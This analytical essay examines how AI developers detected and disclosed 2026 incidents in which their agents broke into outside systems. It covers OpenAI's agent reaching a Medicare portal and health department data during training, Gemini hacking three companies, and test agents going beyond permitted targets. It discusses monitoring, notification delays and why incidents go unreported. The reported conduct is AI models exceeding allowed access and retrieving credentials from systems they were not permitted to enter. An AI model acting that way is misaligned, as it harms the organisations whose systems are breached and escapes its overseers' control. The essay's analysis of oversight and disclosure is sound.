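The UK's AI Security Institute did much better in a test that began on 25 July. It had deliberately allowed internet access, and some models went outside the permitted targets. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Monitoring a single evaluation is far easier than monitoring all of OpenAI's training, but the comparison suggests that real-time monitoring could have saved weeks. Even so, OpenAI didn't hear about the two events involving its model until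 3 August.

The second stage is harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI's central security team knew. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company had wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account. Yet after a month's wait, the account was still unreliable. The email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (the passwords or keys that open other systems), but OpenAI's later public account listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

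OpenAI also needed the agencies' help to understand what had happened. Its agents had obtained information from a Victorian health department system, and whether that information was meant to be public depended on the department's policy. An early, incomplete message would have brought in people with the kind of local knowledge that Hayek argued central planners lack.

It is unclear how far up OpenAI's management the news had reached. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, says that Australia's acting prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September, and that Altman did not mention the matter. The failure was in OpenAI's internal reporting if he didn't know, and in his decision not to mention it if he did.

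On 4 August, OpenAI promised clearer notification and escalation for tests run by outside firms. Within eight days it recorded the Medicare breach, which happened in its own training, and it then took more than four weeks to send the email. The reform for outside tests apparently did little for incidents in OpenAI's own training, much as BP's other businesses seem to have learned too little from Texas City.

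In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breaches and for its response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), he said the company would now notify affected organisations immediately and do more monitoring while training new models.

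A central monitoring team might have caught the breach earlier, and it could connect similar events from different training runs. But the delay arose at headquarters, so giving headquarters more authority would not have shortened it. Ardley could instead set a deadline, such as two days, after which the employee who found an incident may notify the victim without anyone's approval. Some of these messages would be false alarms, and company lawyers would dislike them, but they would still be useful if the victim could quickly check and dismiss the false alarms.

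The government had its own delays because Services Australia, which runs the portal, checked its public inbox only once a day. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the prime minister also wanted to know why government systems had not detected the breach. OpenAI could have saved several days by telephoning someone senior, but organisations that receive warnings also need to make sure somebody reads them.

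The GPT-4o and Grok faults came to light within days because users could see the answers. The Medicare and Irregular break-ins took weeks or months to come to light because most of the evidence was in records that nobody was reading. Ardley's chatbot would probably attract complaints quickly, but its coding agent could alter a client's files without anyone noticing. Headquarters would therefore receive the fewest unprompted warnings about some of the products that most need watching.

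### Which incidents become public

These five cases are a poor sample of AI incidents because companies decide whether to announce many of them. Google did not announce the Gemini break-ins until the Wall Street Journal reported them in September. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that the company thought public disclosure unnecessary. ETV Bharat reports that this was because its safety checks had worked as intended. Google had told the three victims, but other people could not learn from the case until the newspaper reported it.

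Suppliers can also withhold information about incidents. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early August Irregular declined to say whether its mistake had affected any other clients. Irregular later said it had informed all the relevant developers in late July, so it presumably knew about Google when it declined to answer. It may have owed Google confidentiality, but other companies deciding whether to hire Irregular had incomplete information.

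Developers that search harder also find more incidents. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered its three break-ins by going through 141,006 test runs. Suppose one company has 10 incidents, finds nine and publishes them all, while another has 30, finds six and publishes three. The first company looks three times as dangerous despite having a third as many incidents. OpenAI was involved in three of the five cases here, which could mean that its review is worse, that it operates more systems, or that it publishes more about its failures.

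The sample also contains no products that review improved or stopped before release, whether rightly or wrongly. A company could have excellent central review and appear in the news only for its one serious mistake.

All five cases concern chatbots or software agents. None involves a robot or a medical device, which is the most important gap for a company with unrelated products. Nor did any case clearly happen because headquarters misunderstood an unfamiliar product. Such mistakes may be rare, or they may be common but hard to recognise, because people would see a warehouse injury as a machinery accident and might never ask who had reviewed the robot's model.

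Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Mandatory reporting would leave companies less choice about what to publish, but they could still report only the incidents they had looked for and found. In October, OpenAI was checking its agents' activity back to November 2025, so that search would miss anything the agents had done before then.
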